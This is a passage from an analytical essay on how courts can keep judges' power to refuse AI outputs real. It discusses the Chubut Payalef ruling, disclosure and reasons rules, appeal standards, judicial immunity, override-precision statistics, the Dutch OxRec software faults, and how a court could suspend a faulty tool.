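Payalef appealed over the evidence and the sentence, and neither side mentioned AI. The appeal judges noticed the chatbot's line in the ruling themselves, and admitted that they would never have discovered the use of AI without it. In the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had not disclosed which assistant he used or what he had asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. He also seemed to have broken the province's rules on generative AI by failing to protect people's names, and he had signed the ruling without noticing the chatbot's line.

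The word "re-edited" suggests that an earlier version existed. If the judge wrote that version and wanted tidier prose, he had dealt with the objections himself, but if the chatbot wrote it, he may not have considered them at all. The published text could be identical in both cases, so what the judge typed into the chatbot matters a great deal.

In March 2026, Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, restored the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that appeal courts review the reasons a judge publishes and may not examine the deliberation behind them, which the law keeps secret. The AI rules bind judges, but a breach invalidates a ruling only if it causes a party concrete harm or substantially affects a constitutional guarantee. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide Payalef's original objections, which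 the first panel had not ruled on.

The Superior Tribunal also held that judges do not have to account for the materials they accepted or discarded, because such a requirement would threaten their independence. This strongly protects judges who reject an AI draft, but it protects those who copy one just as well. The court insisted that human control must be real, critical and exercised before the ruling, yet the review it allows would rarely reveal that this control was missing.

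The appeal panel's approach could lead courts to annul rulings whose reasons were sound, and it would catch only judges careless enough to leave evidence.

### Three rules on giving reasons

A court that wants judges to mention AI outputs in their reasons can require an explanation when they depart from an output, when they rely on one, or both. The choice affects how easily judges can refuse an output.

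Kentucky's 2011 bail law required judges to give reasons only when they departed from the recommendation, although a couple of words were enough. A stricter version would make agreeing easier than refusing. If a written explanation took ten minutes, a judge who refused five of the day's 20 recommendations would spend an extra 50 minutes, while a judge who accepted them all would spend none. Critics could also quote the explanation if a released defendant committed a crime, which would add to the blame a judge already risks by overriding the recommendation.

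This rule could still help, because a judge who has to write down what the tool missed may realise that it missed nothing. That could prevent some of the poor overrides that Angelova and colleagues found in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges could refuse for any reason. But their study did not test whether having to write reasons would have changed those decisions.

Requiring judges to give reasons only when they rely on an AI output reverses the incentive, making it easier to refuse the output than to use it. Abrahamson's proposal comes close to this, since a judge who considers a score would have to evaluate the tool, while one who leaves it out would have nothing extra to write. Under such a rule, a judge can easily hide a score's influence by reading it, being swayed by it and never mentioning it. Judges also don't have to explain bad refusals.

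If judges have to explain both following and refusing an output, either choice takes the same work. The main danger is that busy judges will paste in a standard paragraph, so the requirement should be short. One or two sentences about the output, added to the reasons the judge must give anyway, would be enough in most cases. Requiring an explanation either way seems the best rule for tools that recommend a decision, as long as the court does not use the explanations to count refusals against individual judges.

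Requiring judges to explain their decision whether they follow an AI output or depart from it goes against the wording of CEPEJ's advice on departures. But it serves much the same purpose, because judges cannot avoid explaining themselves by agreeing with the output.

The burglary defendant with the low PSA scores can illustrate both kinds of explanation. If the judge follows the recommendation, the reasons might read:

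> The assessment recommended release. Both lawyers confirmed that the record it used is correct. I also rely on the defendant's settled address and his employer's letter, which the assessment does not count. I release him on his promise to return.

If the judge refuses it, they might read:

> The assessment recommended release on a promise to return, but it does not take threats to witnesses into account. The prosecution played a recording of the defendant threatening a witness, and the defence had a chance to respond. I release the defendant only under supervision and forbid him to have any contact with that witness.

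Each version includes facts that the parties can dispute and an appeal court can look up. A sentence such as "I have carefully considered the assessment and all the circumstances" would fit any case, so the reader learns nothing from it. The version in which the judge follows the recommendation also avoids the double counting in *Loomis*, because the PSA's nine factors don't include the defendant's address or job.

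For a drafting tool, the judge could instead note which part of the ruling it drafted and what they checked, for instance: "A drafting assistant prepared the summary of the evidence. I compared it with the transcript and corrected two dates."

### What the parties need in order to object

A party often knows the fact that makes an AI output wrong, but the judge does not. To ask the judge to refuse the output, the party needs to know that the court used an AI tool, what information went into it and what came out. The party also needs a chance to respond before the judge decides.

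American sentencing law already covers part of this. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a confidential report. The US Supreme Court's lead opinion concluded that the sentence violated due process because the defendant had no opportunity to deny or explain the information. Wisconsin's courts later applied this reasoning to presentence reports in less serious cases, because defendants are best placed to spot mistakes in them.

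Loomis received the same COMPAS report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his past. He could have challenged any of the answers, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered this sufficient even though he could not see how COMPAS weighted them. But without the weights, a defendant can show that an answer is wrong and still not know how much it matters. If Loomis had proved that he had nine earlier arrests instead of twelve, somebody would have had to run COMPAS again to find out whether his scores changed. A right to have the tool rerun with corrected answers would partly make up for the secrecy.

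Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles parties to a reasoned judgment and to see relevant material in the court's possession. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) reports that no case law has yet settled how these rights apply when a judge uses AI. The EU's AI Act adds a right to a meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, even when the system only assists the judge.

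Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish general explanations of how a system works from specific explanations of how it produced one output. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but gives only general explanations of its predictions. Brazil's INACIA uses a language model to assess whether a case is grounded in law, and gives reasons for each answer.

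A specific explanation is more useful to someone who wants the judge to refuse a particular output. A party can test the stated reasons against the case file, even if they do not reflect how the system reached the result. For example, if INACIA's stated reason for rejecting a claim is that a deadline has passed, the claimant can produce a document that proves otherwise.

None of this helps if the parties do not know that the judge used a tool. In early 2026, a federal trial judge in Texas told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used AI in his work on a case about the state's election law. The following month, the Fifth Circuit appeal court reversed one of his election rulings in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (2026), on legal grounds unrelated to his use of AI. The appeal judges had learned more about that use from the interview than from the court record, and they remarked in a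 footnote that they were not certain whether it was the same case. They added that the public must not get the impression "that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools".

Judges should not have to report everything they type into an AI tool. The Superior Tribunal in Chubut was right that judges need some privacy to think, and a judge might stop testing doubtful ideas if every query became public. A workable rule is that judges tell the parties about any output they could usefully answer, including risk scores, summaries of evidence, proposed outcomes and draft reasons. A judge who uses a search tool to find an earlier case, and then reads it, only needs to cite the case.

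When the parties are told about an AI output matters as much as what they are told. If they first learn about it from the final ruling, they can no longer persuade the judge to refuse it and can only appeal.

### What an appeal court will correct

An appeal court examines some parts of a ruling more closely than others, so its chance of correcting an AI error depends on where the error appears. The table shows how this works in US courts. The standards for law and fact come from the Fifth Circuit's decision in the Texas case, which the judge tried without a jury, and the standard for sentencing comes from Wisconsin.

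| What the judge wrongly took from the tool | How the appeal court reviews it | Likelihood of correction |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of law | Decides the legal question afresh | Good, if a party raises it |
| A finding of fact | Intervenes only for clear error | Low if the finding is plausible |
| Too much weight on a score at sentencing | Asks whether the judge explained the sentence and used proper factors | Low if the written reasons are adequate |

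A precedent invented by AI is one of the easier errors to correct, because the parties can look it up and the appeal court owes no deference to the trial judge's view of the law. An AI summary that makes an honest witness sound evasive is more dangerous, because it may lead the judge to find that the witness lied. That finding may look reasonable on paper, and the appeal court will usually leave it alone.

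Appeal courts defer to the trial judge on such matters because the trial judge was there. In *Loomis*, Roggensack gave the usual explanation that the trial judge is best placed to assess the relevant factors and the defendant's demeanour. That explanation fails if the judge simply adopted a summary that software produced from a transcript. An appeal court would then have good reason to review the finding more strictly, but it would know to do so only if the use of the software were disclosed.

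The party who appeals also has to prove a great deal. In Wisconsin, a defendant who claims the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In Chubut, a defendant who wants a ruling annulled must show concrete harm or a substantial effect on a constitutional guarantee. Both tests are hard to meet when the best evidence is a chat history that only the judge has seen.

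### Faulty orders and requests for correction

Sometimes no appeal is needed, as with two flawed US federal orders from 2025 that PYMNTS mentions. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued one, a ruling with faulty citations in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the other. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts went out before their chambers' usual checks.

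In both cases, the lawyers noticed the mistakes and told the court, and the judge withdrew the order. This is the quickest remedy, and it suits errors visible in the order itself. But it depends on a party who reads the ruling critically and can check the sources, which a debtor in Los Angeles who never responded to the lawsuit is unlikely to do.

By their accounts, neither judge knew that their staff had used the tool, so neither had decided to trust it. A rule requiring staff to label AI-assisted drafts would have given the judges the chance to check or reject the text.

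### Discipline and damages

An appeal can change the result for the party, while discipline punishes the judge without changing the result. The judge in Esquel was investigated after the ruling came to light, according to La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025). The Superior Tribunal later confirmed that judges in Chubut have an enforceable duty to follow the AI rules, even though a breach does not automatically invalidate a ruling. A judge there could therefore be disciplined over a conviction that still stands.

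An advantage of discipline is that it can address careless checking even when the outcome was right. But it could also discourage openness, because a judge who discloses using AI gives investigators a place to start. To limit this, a disciplinary body could focus on whether the judge checked the output and treat concealment as worse than an honest mistake. It should not punish a judge merely for following an output that turned out to be wrong or refusing one that turned out to be right.

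Damages are the least promising remedy, at least in the United States. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada state judge handling his family law case, claiming that she had relied "wholly" on AI to issue a ruling. American judges are normally immune from such lawsuits, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The exceptions are acts that are not judicial in nature and acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both applied because a ruling without human thought is not a judicial act, and a judge has no power to delegate an entire decision.

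A federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the opinion. To decide whether an act is judicial, the court asked whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling in a pending case easily met this test. The test concerns the kind of act the judge performed, so how she arrived at the ruling made no difference.

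The case does not establish that a judge may let AI decide. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* (2026), the court did not determine whether Parlade had used AI or whether such use would be lawful. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used it.

Phillips was also a weak advocate for the argument. A magistrate judge had noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least his tenth federal case alleging misconduct connected with state courts, and that none had succeeded. He cited no authority for his claim that delegating a decision to AI removes a judge's jurisdiction. A better-argued case might get a fuller answer, but probably the same one, because immunity would still depend only on the kind of act the judge had performed.

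Judicial immunity means that a person harmed by an AI output the judge didn't check gets no compensation from the judge, which is a serious problem when an appeal comes too late. But immunity also protects judges who refuse AI outputs. If a judge overrides a tool's recommendation to detain a defendant, and the defendant injures someone after release, the victim normally cannot sue the judge for that decision.

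## Testing whether the power to refuse is real

Appeals, discipline and lawsuits deal with one ruling at a time, and a single ruling rarely shows whether the judge could really have refused the AI output behind it. A judge who approved a recommendation in two minutes may have recognised an easy case, or may have had forty more to finish that day. To tell whether judges can really refuse, a court has to check across many decisions how often the outputs were wrong and what the judges did in those cases.

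### Why the override rate proves nothing on its own

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that judges decide against. Suppose two courts each use the same tool to answer a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases, and the tool is wrong in 100 cases at each court. The judges at each court override it 100 times.

| | Court A | Court B | A court that always follows |
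|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong outputs | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Overrides of correct outputs | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 90 | 30 | 100 |
| Total errors | 180 | 60 | 100 |

Judges in both courts override 10 percent of AI outputs, but Court A makes three times as many errors as Court B and would have made fewer by never overriding. Its judges showed no ability to spot mistakes. One output in ten was wrong, so 100 cases chosen at random would also have included about 10 wrong ones.

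The courts differ in override precision, the share of overrides in which the tool was in fact wrong. Call this share *p*, the number of overrides *N*, and the number of wrong outputs *E*. Each override of a wrong output removes an error and each override of a correct output adds one, so

total errors = *E* − *pN* + (1 − *p*)*N* = *E* + *N*(1 − 2*p*)

Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them reject wrong outputs, because the last term is negative only when *p* is greater than one half. Court A's precision is 10 percent and Court B's is 70 percent.

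This standard is demanding. Judges with a precision of 30 percent would find the tool's mistakes at three times the rate of chance, yet they would still raise the number of errors from 100 to 140. The standard also becomes harder to meet as tools improve. If the tool were wrong in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, judges who overrode it 100 times could not exceed 20 percent precision even if they caught every mistake.

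The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, which is true only of yes-or-no questions. A judge may correctly reject a recommended sentence of five years and then impose two when the right sentence was four. For decisions like that, precision must be higher than one half for overrides to do more good than harm.

The threshold also moves when one kind of error is worse than the other. An override then reduces the expected harm if

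*p* > harm of the error it may create ÷ (harm of the error it may create + harm of the error it may correct)

Suppose a court considers an unnecessary detention twice as harmful as a release that ends in a missed hearing. A judge who overrides a recommendation to detain may correct the more harmful error, so these overrides reduce harm overall if their precision is above one third. A judge who overrides a recommendation to release may create the more harmful error, so the precision must be above two thirds. A court should therefore calculate precision separately for each direction, and it must disclose how it weighs the two errors.

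People can override an algorithm often but with low precision, and not only in invented examples. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports an experiment in which people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations tended to make smaller adjustments where its errors were larger. Letting people intervene made them more willing to use the algorithm but may have made the decisions less accurate.

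### The rates and the records behind them

Override precision describes only the outputs that judges rejected. To find out about the ones they followed as well, a court needs two more rates:

under-reliance rate = correct outputs the judges rejected ÷ all correct outputs

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs the judges followed but would have got right alone ÷ all wrong outputs they would have got right alone

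Court A's under-reliance rate is 90 out of 900, or 10 percent, and Court B's is 30 out of 900, or about 3 percent. The over-reliance rate is harder to calculate because it depends on what the judges would have decided without the tool. Court B's judges followed 30 wrong outputs. If they would have made the same mistake without the tool in 18 of those cases, it misled them in the other 12. If they would also have been right without the tool in the 70 cases where they overrode it, their over-reliance rate is 12 out of 82, or about 15 percent. A court that knew only the final decisions might blame the tool for all 30 mistakes.

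Few courts could calculate these rates from an ordinary case file. They would need to keep the following records.

| Record | What the court can do with it |
|---|---|
| The output, the information behind it and the version of the tool | Find every case that a fault affected |
| Whether and when the judge opened the output | Separate following an output from declining to use it |
| Any provisional decision made before opening it | Estimate what the judge would have decided alone |
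| The final decision and a short reason | Count overrides and see which facts prompted them |
| A later check of the right answer | Calculate precision and both reliance rates |

Times in the log give limited evidence of whether a judge reviewed a draft. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one decision will rarely prove automation bias, and suggest that experts could examine time stamps for signs of inattention. A judge who approved a long draft nine seconds after opening it can't have read it. An approval after four minutes is much harder to interpret, since some files need only four minutes.

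### What a checklist can and cannot find

A court could avoid most of this work by filling in a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of how well people oversee a system. A checklist might ask whether the overseers have had training, whether someone has told them about their tendency to trust AI too much, and whether the system has a stop button.

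Such questions take little effort to answer and can expose an obvious failure. If the software gives judges no way to discard a draft, a court doesn't need an experiment to show that their authority is defective. But a court could answer every question satisfactorily even if its judges had never caught a mistake.

In a performance test, people work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. This provides direct evidence, but it takes time and expertise. The results may not apply to another court, and they can become outdated when the tool is updated or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding performance tests where the checklist results are not clear enough.

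They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. A court can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which results would lead it to change the tool or stop using it.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

In one performance test, other judges re-decide a sample of the court's past cases from the same files, without seeing the tool's output or the original decision. A majority vote of three reviewers, as in the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles, gives a steadier standard than one reviewer.

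Court B would learn more by reviewing all 100 overrides and a random 100 of the 900 cases in which judges followed the tool than by drawing a simple random sample from all its cases. A simple random sample of 100 would contain only about 10 overrides, too few to estimate precision. If the reviewers found 3 wrong outputs in the 100 cases in which judges followed the tool, the court would estimate 27 among all 900, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 76.

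The reviewers' answer can't be treated as the truth either. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that nothing outside legal procedure can establish whether a court's decision was correct, so one legal procedure can be checked only by another. Judges disagree even when no software is involved, as the magistrates in Harris County often did. A court could measure this ordinary disagreement by having the reviewers also decide some cases that were first decided without the tool. Only disagreement beyond that level would suggest that the tool made a difference.

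Reviewers who work only from the case file may also misjudge the best overrides. If a judge departed from a recommendation because of what a witness said at the hearing, a reviewer without a recording will probably count the override as a mistake. Reviewers could vote before and after reading the judge's reasons, and a large change between the votes would show how much the file had left out. This kind of review works best for questions that a file can settle, such as whether a claim was filed on time, and worst for decisions that depend on hearing people speak.

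### Planting known errors

A court can test whether judges catch wrong AI outputs by planting known errors in closed or mock cases, which avoids arguments about the right answer. If judges catch 24 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 63 to 90 percent. The court would need about 250 planted errors to narrow this to five points either way.

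Even a precise catch rate can mislead, because a judge who rejected everything would catch all 30 errors. The test has to include correct outputs too, in about the proportion that judges meet in real work. Suppose the 30 errors are among 300 outputs, and the judges catch 24 of them but also reject 27 of the 270 correct outputs. Then only 24 of their 51 overrides are right, a precision of 47 percent. Although they catch four fifths of the tool's mistakes, they end up with 33 errors (6 missed and 27 introduced), compared with 30 if they had always followed the tool.

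If the court had used only 30 correct outputs and the judges had rejected the same tenth of them, precision would have appeared to be 89 percent. A test with too high a share of incorrect outputs makes judges look much better at refusing than they are.

The planted errors should also resemble the errors the tool actually makes, including omissions, which are harder to plant and find than invented citations. The court could use mistakes that came to light when judges decided old cases again.

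A court must not plant errors in live cases, since a judge who missed one would harm a real person. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project in Amsterdam and Tilburg, notes that experiments on how judges and machines work together are especially difficult in courts because people's liberty is at stake. Mock cases avoid this problem, but judges who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual. A poor result is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, unless the judges work under their normal time limits and caseload.

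### Varying what judges see

A court can still gather evidence from live cases without using false outputs by showing judges genuine outputs in a random share of cases, as Dane County did with the PSA. Comparing those cases with the rest picks up changes in judges' decisions that they don't notice themselves, but it does not identify which overrides were right.

The trial also has to be large. Dane County's 1,891 cases gave a standard error of 2 percentage points for the change in agreement. With 200 cases in each half, the standard error would be more than 4 points, and the court could not distinguish a change the size of Dane County's from chance. Small courts would have to pool their cases or wait years to collect enough.

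*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. It does not assess whether the algorithm or the human was right.

A court could adapt this to draft rulings, where the right answer is often in dispute. Half of a group of judges would receive a mock case with a draft in favour of the claimant, and the other half would receive the same case with an equally well-written draft in favour of the defendant. If 80 percent of the first group found for the claimant but only 35 percent of the second, many judges would be following the draft. If about 60 percent of each group found for the claimant, the judges would probably be reaching their own conclusions. This test is less informative for risk scores, because a sensible judge should give a score some weight.

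Where cases are assigned at random, a court can also compare judges with each other, or compare the same judges at different times. If judges override 12 percent of recommendations in quiet weeks and 4 percent in busy ones, while the mix of cases and the tool's error rate stay the same, the most likely explanation is lack of time, and the judges' authority in busy weeks is partly a formality. The comparison is weaker if busy weeks bring different cases, for example after a holiday with many arrests. Comparing individual judges' accuracy takes far more data than most courts have, as the imprecise estimates in the mid-Atlantic study suggest.

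### Why the judge in each case cannot do this alone

These tests need records from many cases, and a judge deciding one case has neither the records nor the time. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) applies this concern to the oversight that the EU's AI Act requires courts to arrange for high-risk tools. Courts may give this task to the judges who use the tools. Each "judge-in-the-loop" would then review every output and decide whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Banks examines these judges' responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases, and concludes that overseeing such systems is too big a task for them alone. Banks proposes a different role for judges in oversight and argues that it would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

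If a fault spoils 2 percent of a tool's outputs, a judge who uses the tool in 100 cases a year will see it about twice and has no reason to connect the two errors. A court with 50 such judges will have about 100 examples a year.

A Dutch case shows how long a fault can last when nobody checks for patterns across cases. The Dutch probation service advises judges on suspects and offenders, and since 2018 it has used a tool called OxRec to estimate the risk of reoffending. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported three faults in the software in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. One was that the software used the prisoners' formula for non-prisoners and the non-prisoners' formula for prisoners. Another was that it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, according to the government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie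 onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026).

The inspectorate estimated from simulations that correct software would have changed the risk category for general reoffending in about 21 percent of cases, usually to a higher one, and the category for violent reoffending in about 6 percent. The service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release that rounds the 21 percent up to "approximately a quarter".

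A human always made the final assessment, and the probation service's training material described the algorithms as support only. But the service told staff in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and in some situations it encouraged them to adopt the result. It also explained the tool too little for them to recognise when it was less reliable. Staff had the formal authority to refuse the result, but that was almost no use against a fault such as a wrong weight in the software. A judge reading the probation report had even less chance of noticing such a fault.

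The case concerns probation officers more than judges, and the inspectorate did not study how much the scores changed the advice or the sentences. The government says it is impossible to know whether correct scores would have led to different advice, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. If officers had recorded a provisional assessment before opening OxRec, the service could at least have counted how often they changed it after seeing the score.

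Doctors face a similar problem. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that making a doctor check every AI output moves responsibility for safety from the developers to the doctor, and that patients cannot rely on the doctor's check as a failsafe.

### Oversight by a dedicated body

A paper from Tilburg University, *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026), proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions. It argues that judges should not bear sole responsibility for systems they may not fully control. Dedicated bodies would oversee the tools by combining "human design" with "human review", which seems to mean that people would shape how the system works before judges use it and examine its results afterwards. The paper also discusses the criticism that human oversight can lend legitimacy to the indiscriminate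 use of AI, since a promise that a judge will check everything makes it easier to buy an untested tool.

Such a body could run the tests described above, compare software with its published formula, and tell every judge about a mistake that one of them had found, but it could not replace the judge's power to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "over the loop", who set objectives and review overall performance. People who approve every decision end up rubber-stamping when the volume is high, while those who review overall performance detect harm to individuals late. If a score belongs to a man with the same name as the defendant, the judge has to refuse it that day, because a committee that reads the quarterly figures will find the mistake too late to help the defendant.

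The two forms of oversight also catch different faults. Judges are well placed to notice a fact missing from one file, and a court that relied only on a central body would lose that correction. The central body is well placed to notice that a tool is wrong about drug users in general, which judges alone would probably not catch.

### Whether monitoring threatens judicial independence

The strongest objection to these measurements is that they could be used to control judges. A court president who knew each judge's override precision could use it to decide promotions. Judges who expected that would have a new reason to follow the tool, so the test would destroy the freedom it was meant to measure. China's deviation warnings show that this danger is plausible.

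Scores for individual judges would also mostly reflect chance. If a judge caught 8 of 10 planted errors, the judge's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent, so a court that ranked its judges on these scores would often reward luck.

One reply is to report only totals for a whole court. This removes most of the pressure, but people could still infer a lot about each judge from the total for a three-judge court, so small courts would have to be combined. Totals can also conceal a serious problem. Suppose two judges each make 50 overrides, and one is right 45 times and the other 10 times. Their joint precision is 55 percent, which looks acceptable, but the first judge removed a net 40 errors and the second added a net 30. Feedback that only the judge sees could help the second judge without giving anyone else a score to use.

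Another reply is to let the judiciary control the monitoring, so that ministers never hold data about how particular judges decide. The Dutch inspectorate belongs to the executive. That is tolerable when it examines a probation service, but would be much harder to accept if it examined rulings. But judges also need protection from their superiors, so the people who run the tests should have no part in promotion, discipline or the assignment of cases, and should delete judges' names once they have linked the records they need.

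A judiciary that has bought a tool and praised it in public may prefer not to learn that the tool performs badly, so outside statisticians could check the test's methods and the court could publish the totals. It should include the rates of both over-reliance (accepting wrong outputs) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones). Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount AI outputs too much, and a court that counted only over-reliance could improve its figures by encouraging judges to reject everything.

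With these limits, the objection is a good reason to avoid scoring individual judges, but not to avoid testing. Without testing, nobody can tell whether the tool has already reduced judges' independence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and argues that oversight without such assessment could even leave the people affected worse off.

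### Suspending a tool for the whole court

A judge who refuses an output in one case cannot protect defendants in other courtrooms from the same fault in the tool. The judiciary should therefore have the power to suspend the tool for everyone, because a minister with that power could influence judges' work.

The Netherlands shows how slow a suspension can be. The inspectorate told the probation service's leaders about its first findings in July 2025. It recommended that the service repair the faults as soon as possible, or halt OxRec if it could not repair them soon. It also acknowledged the service's view that a halt would seriously disrupt operations. The service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn and paused the tool on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have used it roughly 25,000 times between the warning and the pause.

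The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid attributes the delay to careful preparation. The service first agreed the pause with the prosecution service, the judiciary and the prison service. Its staff would keep assessing risk using a structured questionnaire and their professional judgement, and a second person or a group of colleagues would check their advice. The service kept using its separate tools for sex offenders because the inspectorate had found no software faults in them. It planned to verify the whole OxRec program before restarting it. In the government's Algorithm Register, the *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* page, last changed four days after the pause, lists the tool's status as "In development".

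A court with a fallback ready could suspend the tool within days. It would need a written method for working without the tool, staff who still know how to use that method, and a rule that relaxes deadlines and caseload targets during a suspension.

The court should also decide in advance what triggers a suspension. A confirmed software fault that changes many outputs is a clear case. One bad month is less clear, because the number of errors varies by chance. If a tool is normally wrong in 10 percent of cases and the court checks 50 a month, it should expect 5 errors a month, but it will find 9 or more about once every 17 months by chance. After such a month, the court sensibly could check a larger sample at once and suspend the tool if the error rate is still high. If a fault could keep people in jail, the court might reasonably suspend the tool first and check afterwards.

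Suspending the tool will also harm some people if judges make more mistakes without it. The court can estimate this harm only if it has measured how its judges decide unaided, which is another reason to keep showing them the tool's output in only some cases.

When a private company supplies the tool, the contract can make suspending it practical or almost impossible. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop function, but that requirement does not settle who pays, who may inspect the software or what happens to the files. The contract terms on these points follow from what a court would have to do to suspend the tool.

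| What the court has to do | Term it needs in the contract |
|---|---|
| Stop quickly | A right to suspend at any time, with no penalty and no minimum level of use |
| Find the fault | Access to the model or formula, the software and the logs, with permission to test them and publish the results |
| Identify the affected cases | Numbered versions, notice before any change, and stored inputs so that the court can run old cases again |
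| Keep working | Export of files and notes in a form that other software can read |
| Restart safely | A duty on the supplier to repair the fault and pass the court's tests again |

Access to the formula may be the hardest term to obtain and the most useful. The Dutch inspectorate could compare OxRec's software with the original because the formula was public. Wisconsin's courts could not have made the same comparison with COMPAS while Northpointe kept its weights secret. Control over versions matters more for language models, since a supplier may replace the model behind a drafting tool without the judge seeing any change. The court's earlier test results would then apply to a product its judges no longer use.
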